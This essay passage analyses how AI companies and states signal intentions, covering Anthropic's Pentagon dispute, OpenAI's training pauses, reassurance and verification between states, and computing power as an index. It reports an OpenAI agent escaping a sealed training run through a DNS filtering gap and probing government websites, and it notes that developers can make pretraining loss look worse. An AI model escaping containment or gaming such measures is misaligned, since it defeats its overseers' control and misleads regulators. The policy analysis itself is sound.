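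The evidence comes from one crisis, and the Soviet leaders chose which messages to send privately. If they used the private channel for things they meant seriously, private statements would have looked more influential even if the channel itself added nothing. Still, the result is some evidence against the view that people pay attention to a message only if it is publicly costly.

### How private talk can inform

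Reputation is one explanation for why governments believe private messages. *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager 2010) gives another, starting with an exchange in the autumn of 1876. Russia asked Germany what it would do if Russia went to war with Austria-Hungary. Germany replied, very delicately, that it could not guarantee its neutrality. The reply was private, required no sacrifice to send, and was too vague to put Germany's reputation at stake. Yet from then on Russia expected Germany to support Austria.

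In earlier models, the target of a threat could only give in or stand firm. In Trager's model, one state sends a costless private message, and the target then decides whether to go ahead with the disputed action and also whether to prepare for conflict. Finally, each side decides whether to go to war. Preparation can improve the target's chances of winning and make war less costly for it, so a state that threatens without meaning to fight may provoke an attack. In practice, the target might also look for new allies. Germany knew in 1876 that even a tacit threat could push Russia towards France, and accepted the risk.

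Suppose, to simplify, that a threat has an even chance of winning a concession and an even chance of driving the target into a hostile alliance, which would be a loss of 4 for the threatening state. A state that values the concession at 10 expects to gain 3 by making the threat (half of 10, minus half of 4). A state that values it at 2 expects to lose 1, so it does not make the threat. The target can therefore infer from a threat that the issue matters to the state making it.

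This resembles the separating condition, except that the cost comes from the target's reaction. In Trager's example, a message that the sender must spend $100 to send is a costly signal. If the message is free but leads the receiver to take $100 from the sender, it is still cheap talk in the game theorist's sense. Some writers call both costly, which makes every informative signal of resolve costly by definition. Jervis came close to Trager's idea in 1970, when he observed that a state that professes hostility may provoke a reaction that makes hostility its best policy.

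The same reaction can make a resolved state keep silent. If it expects its opponent to fight and thinks the opponent underestimates it, a warning would only give the opponent time to prepare. Some wars in the model happen for this reason, although a free message would have prevented them. In Trager's simulations, communication of this kind still made conflict less likely overall.

The mechanism gives less reason to believe private assurances than private threats. A bluffer runs a risk if the target believes his threat, because the target may arm itself. But someone who falsely promises peace wants the other side to believe him and lower its guard. Trager's mechanism would make his promise informative only if being trusted could hurt him. In another of Trager's examples, an airline is hiring both a pilot and a steward. The pilot's job pays more, but an applicant who has never flown a plane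 has a good reason not to claim he can, because he would be in danger if the airline believed him.

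## Promises and verification between AI companies and states

An AI company can promise to test its models thoroughly, or to stop training them if something goes wrong. Outsiders cannot see most of this work, and a careless company has as much reason as a careful one to make the promise. Writers on AI policy have mainly approached this problem through costly-signal theory. They make little use of Jervis's distinction between signals and indices, so describing their examples in his terms goes beyond what they argued.

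### Evidence that companies can offer

In an October 2023 brief for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner gave early AI examples of Quek's four kinds of cost. A developer ties its hands by publicly committing to test its models, and sinks costs by building large testing facilities. It takes on instalment costs by accepting continuing verification, or tools that track how data centres use AI chips. Their example of a reducible cost is investing in models whose workings people can interpret.

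These measures can distinguish a sincere company from a pretender only if the pretender would give up more by adopting them. A testing facility costs both about the same, and a company indifferent to safety can still use it to find faults that would annoy customers. Chip accounting looks more promising because it would keep a company from secretly training a forbidden model, while a company with no such plan would lose mainly some privacy.

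One of the brief's case studies covers Anthropic's decision to hold back its language model, Claude, until another company had released a similarly capable product. Imbrie and his colleagues took this as evidence that Anthropic wanted to avoid the corner-cutting that ChatGPT's release seemed to have set off, and they classed the delay as an instalment cost. But a company that doubted its model was good enough, or lacked the computers to serve many customers, would also have waited. The brief acknowledges that companies may think about costs differently from governments, and that not all signals are intentional. Jervis would have called an unintentional signal an index if observers relied on it.

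In *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, Rosenstock (2023) uses "signal" for anything observable that carries information about a company, including what it leaves unsaid, so her term covers both Jervis's signals and his indices. She asks how hard it would be to send each signal without the conduct it is supposed to indicate. Companies can send cheap signals without changing what they do, but expensive ones may make them uncompetitive.

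One option she raises is to rely on "natural" by-products of development, which come close to indices. Job advertisements might be an example. A company that advertises for many security engineers probably wants to hire them, and outsiders can count the advertisements. But once companies know outsiders are counting, they can advertise posts they don't mean to fill. Rosenstock lists this problem under "gamification".

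### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic wanted assurances that the US government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026) that the government refused any restrictions. According to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government*, War Secretary Pete Hegseth then labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and several lawsuits followed. Seven other companies, including OpenAI and Google, signed agreements with the Pentagon covering their models.

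A limit on how customers may use a model costs its maker nothing until an important customer objects. Anthropic's limits were therefore close to cheap talk until the dispute, when the company incurred legal fees, lost government business and faced the damage that an official security warning can do to its relations with other customers. Its conduct is more informative because other firms signed agreements, which suggests that companies under the same pressure do not all hold out, though signing doesn't prove that those firms accepted every use.

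Other motives could also explain Anthropic's refusal. Holding out may have helped it recruit staff and win customers who distrust military uses of AI. The company may also have expected the government to give way, in which case it thought it was risking less when it first refused than hindsight suggests. Its continued refusal after the designation is better evidence, because by then it knew the consequences. Even so, an observer can infer little from this about whether Anthropic would keep a different promise, such as one to slow down while a competitor was catching up.

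The Pentagon drew a different conclusion from the same conduct. On 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, November 2026) explains that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. A court in California had found a parallel designation to be unconstitutional retaliation. Evidence that Anthropic would enforce its limits could reassure citizens who feared surveillance, but the stronger that evidence was, the more reason the Pentagon had to worry about depending on a supplier that might not follow its instructions.

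### OpenAI's pause in training

On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, reached the public internet during a training run meant to be sealed off from it. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), the agent contacted a public chatbot through a gap in the filtering of the system that translates website names into network addresses. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. It announced the wider pause on 25 September and ended it on 1 October.

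OpenAI promised to resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", according to Condon (2026) in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. OpenAI itself would decide when it was confident. The Chinese newspaper 北京商报 reported in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) that OpenAI would abandon the affected run and start a new one, while ChatGPT and the service for outside developers continued as normal. The pause therefore had a modest effect on the company, which lost one training run and up to eleven days of research, but no sales directly.

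A company that cared only about its own interests might have done the same, since it would not want to risk legal trouble from agents roaming the internet. Condon also describes pressure from lawmakers and reports that the announcement came hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites. Two weeks earlier, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) had described resignations, public warnings from former researchers, and a shortage of computing power so severe that OpenAI stopped taking new subscribers to its $200 plan. A company short of chips gives up less by pausing training, and may even gain if it can use those chips for paying customers.

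The pause was also OpenAI's second in three months. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that security upgrades made after an earlier attack on the AI company Hugging Face had proved insufficient. An observer can take the second pause as evidence that OpenAI is willing to stop training, but also as evidence that OpenAI's confidence is a poor test of when to resume.

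In Jervis's terms, the announcement was a signal. An actual halt could have served as an index, but outsiders could not see whether the computers had stopped. OpenAI's incident report may be better evidence of its intentions, because it contained the embarrassing admission that the company's safety case had assumed the model could not reach the live internet. The admission is weaker evidence if OpenAI expected others to find out. Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had separately said that agents apparently from OpenAI tried to hack a Department of Education website.

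Anthropic has since announced a longer delay. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it would postpone the first stage of training its next frontier model by at least six weeks, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) in the Chinese technology publication 机器之心. A six-week delay should set Anthropic back more than an eleven-day one, but only if it would otherwise have been ready to begin. Outsiders would need to see its plans and chip supply to know that.

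### Reassurance between states

Foreign governments may treat a company's conduct as evidence about its country. Patell and Guest (2026) cite research showing that Chinese military researchers saw the abilities of Google DeepMind, a private firm's laboratory, as an extension of American state power. Their paper, *Demonstrating Restraint*, examines what the United States could do if rivals feared it would use powerful AI to threaten their survival, since rivals who were frightened enough might attack first. They use "restraint" to mean deciding not to pose such a threat even after acquiring the means.

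They describe two reasons why today's assurances may not convince. First, the balance of power may change, so good behaviour now is weak evidence of good behaviour later, as with Yoder's rising states. A penalty that looks large today could also be trivial to a country that AI has made far richer. Second, leaders and their aims change. The usual models of costly signals assume that a sender's intentions stay fixed, but a rival has to worry about presidents who haven't yet been elected, and about how gaining great power might change the present one.

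Public promises have both problems. Audience costs are already weak for assurances and help little here. A state also cares less about losing other governments' cooperation once it no longer needs it.

Sunk costs fail to reassure for a different reason. Suppose avoiding an attack is worth 50 to the United States whether it is restrained or aggressive, but an aggressive United States expects a further 100 from dominating its rivals later. A restrained government would spend up to 50 on reassurance, and an aggressive one up to 150. The aggressive government will therefore match anything the restrained one would spend, which is the reverse of the separating condition. Patell and Guest make the same objection to instalment costs.

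They consider reducible costs more promising, and suggest that the United States could place assets in escrow, which it would forfeit if it broke its commitment. Suppose the deposit in the example is worth 120. An aggressive government that attacked would gain 100 but lose 120, so it would keep its word and recover the deposit. Its rivals still couldn't tell whether the government was aggressive, but they would have less need to know. The deposit would also restrain a new president, unless he valued domination at more than 120.

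Patell and Guest doubt that any deposit could be large enough if AI made domination extremely valuable, and they note that such arrangements have little precedent. Whoever held the assets would also have to be able to keep them from a country with overwhelming power.

A more drastic possibility is to remove the option to attack, as a state does when it abolishes its army. Patell and Guest call this a foreclosure guarantee. The United States could build AI systems that are unable to do dangerous things, such as design new weapons or carry out devastating cyberattacks, or that refuse to do them even when an operator asks. Patell and Guest list many difficulties with this. Developers cannot yet make models refuse reliably, and anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can cheaply undo its training to refuse. General scientific research could still produce weapons.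 A harmless system might help build a harmful successor, and a guarantee strong enough to prevent that could also stop people from correcting mistakes.

Patell and Guest's case for restraint rests partly on rivals' uncertainty. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that AI could give anyone a dominant advantage, a 50 per cent chance that the United States would then get it, and a 40 per cent chance that it would abuse it. The overall danger is 10 per cent. Halving the chance of abuse lowers the overall danger to 5 per cent, which might be enough to make a preventive war look too risky. Rivals may also expect to catch up eventually, so the reassurance might not have to last forever. Patell and Guest think several weak measures together could provide this reassurance, though they concede that none would be enough for a rival who was certain of both American dominance and hostility.

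### What verification changes

Verification lets a rival check whether the other side is keeping a promise, rather than take it on trust. Patell and Guest, following work by Baker and colleagues in 2025, say inspectors must establish both that the AI systems they know about lack the forbidden abilities or tendencies and that there are no powerful systems they don't know about.

Neither part is ready. Patell and Guest call the technologies for checking known systems "relatively nascent", and the work is harder when the developer wants to keep its methods secret. Hardware that enforces limits on how a chip can be used could take several years to develop, according to an estimate they cite. Ruling out hidden systems might require tracking large amounts of computing power throughout the country, which they describe as relatively invasive.

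A thorough inspection of declared sites cannot settle whether there are hidden ones. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that its rival has a secret programme. If a nationwide search would find such a programme 60 per cent of the time, a search that finds nothing lowers the probability to about 9 per cent. Inspecting only the declared sites would leave it at 20 per cent, unless they contained some trace of the secret programme.

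Even at a declared site, inspectors may see more than they can pass on. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined how far AI was speeding up research at the company. METR reported that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers move faster. A company with something to hide could give the same reason, so readers can infer little about Anthropic from the redactions.

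In Jervis's terms, Anthropic's internal records could be indices for METR, but the public receives METR's statement about them, which is a signal. The value of that signal depends on METR's competence and reputation. METR had secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material, so readers at least know how much they are taking on trust. METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

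Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. They would verify safety practices and report incidents. OpenAI has also committed to embedded evaluators, according to 机器之心. A company would probably find it harder to deceive people who work there every day than people who visit for a week, but evaluators who depend on its goodwill for access may hesitate to criticise it.

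SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have also agreed to outside audits under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026. Each company is to hire an auditor and form an internal safety team by 31 December. They are to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying the companies "will aim" to have independent board committees review compliance by the same date.

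As of 6 December, the audits were still only planned. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no set date for finishing their work. All six companies have agreed to hire an auditor, so hiring one won't help anyone tell careful companies from careless ones. Observers could learn more from a company missing the deadline, or from the auditors' findings if companies cannot choose what the auditors see.

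### Computing power as an index

People searching for undeclared AI systems usually look for computing power. Training a leading model has required thousands of specialised chips, which take up space and use a great deal of electricity. Companies buy these chips to build and run models, so outsiders can reasonably treat them as an index of what a company can do. Lawmakers have relied on a similar inference in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which both use a threshold of 10²⁶ operations (the individual calculations performed in training) to identify the models that most need regulation.

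On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer gave reason to doubt that inference in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, and that public estimates had typically been too high. *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (Radar Digital, 2026) summarises the explanation that better algorithms had made computing power an insufficient indicator of what a model can do.

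Nobody faked this index, unlike the quiet test range at Pokhran, but it still failed. Anthropic kept its figures secret, as AI companies usually do. The observers' theory linking computing power to ability was also out of date, so even an accurate count of the chips could have misled them about the model.

Anthropic's disclosure is itself a signal that outsiders can't easily check. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing the figures had a competitive downside, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic also wants regulators to lower the threshold to 10²⁵ operations, which McCandlish thinks may affect Anthropic more than most other developers. That is a reason to believe him. But a company looking for investors has an obvious reason to advertise that it can build leading models cheaply.

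The news matters for agreements between states because a smaller secret programme is easier to hide. If a search in the earlier example now found only 30 per cent of secret programmes, finding nothing would lower the probability that one exists from 20 per cent to 15 per cent, instead of to 9 per cent as before. In *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called the disclosure really bad news for most proposed agreements that depend on monitoring computing power.

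Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the size of AI training runs from public information, was less sure. He halved his guess for some earlier Claude models, from the equivalent of about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips to about 25,000. But he pointed out that a statement about "most" models leaves room for the strongest to have used more. If Claude Fable 5 needed 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and newer methods cut that to a third, a secret project would still need 10²⁶ to match it. Monitoring large clusters might therefore still catch the most dangerous projects for a while.

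OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed in November that companies set common limits using pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan objected that this measure doesn't capture what models learn later through reinforcement learning, in which developers reward successful behaviour. According to figures from his article reported by 机器之心, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model (0.876 against 0.902) but also scored lower on Anthropic's index of general ability (137 against 149), so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

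Kaplan also argued that developers could easily make their pretraining loss look worse without weakening the finished model, for example by changing how they end that stage of training. Customers buy a model for its general ability, not its pretraining loss, so a developer who wanted to understate that ability would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results, and an auditor might catch the lie. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning but combine it with tests of finished models, and have embedded evaluators examine the strongest models before release.
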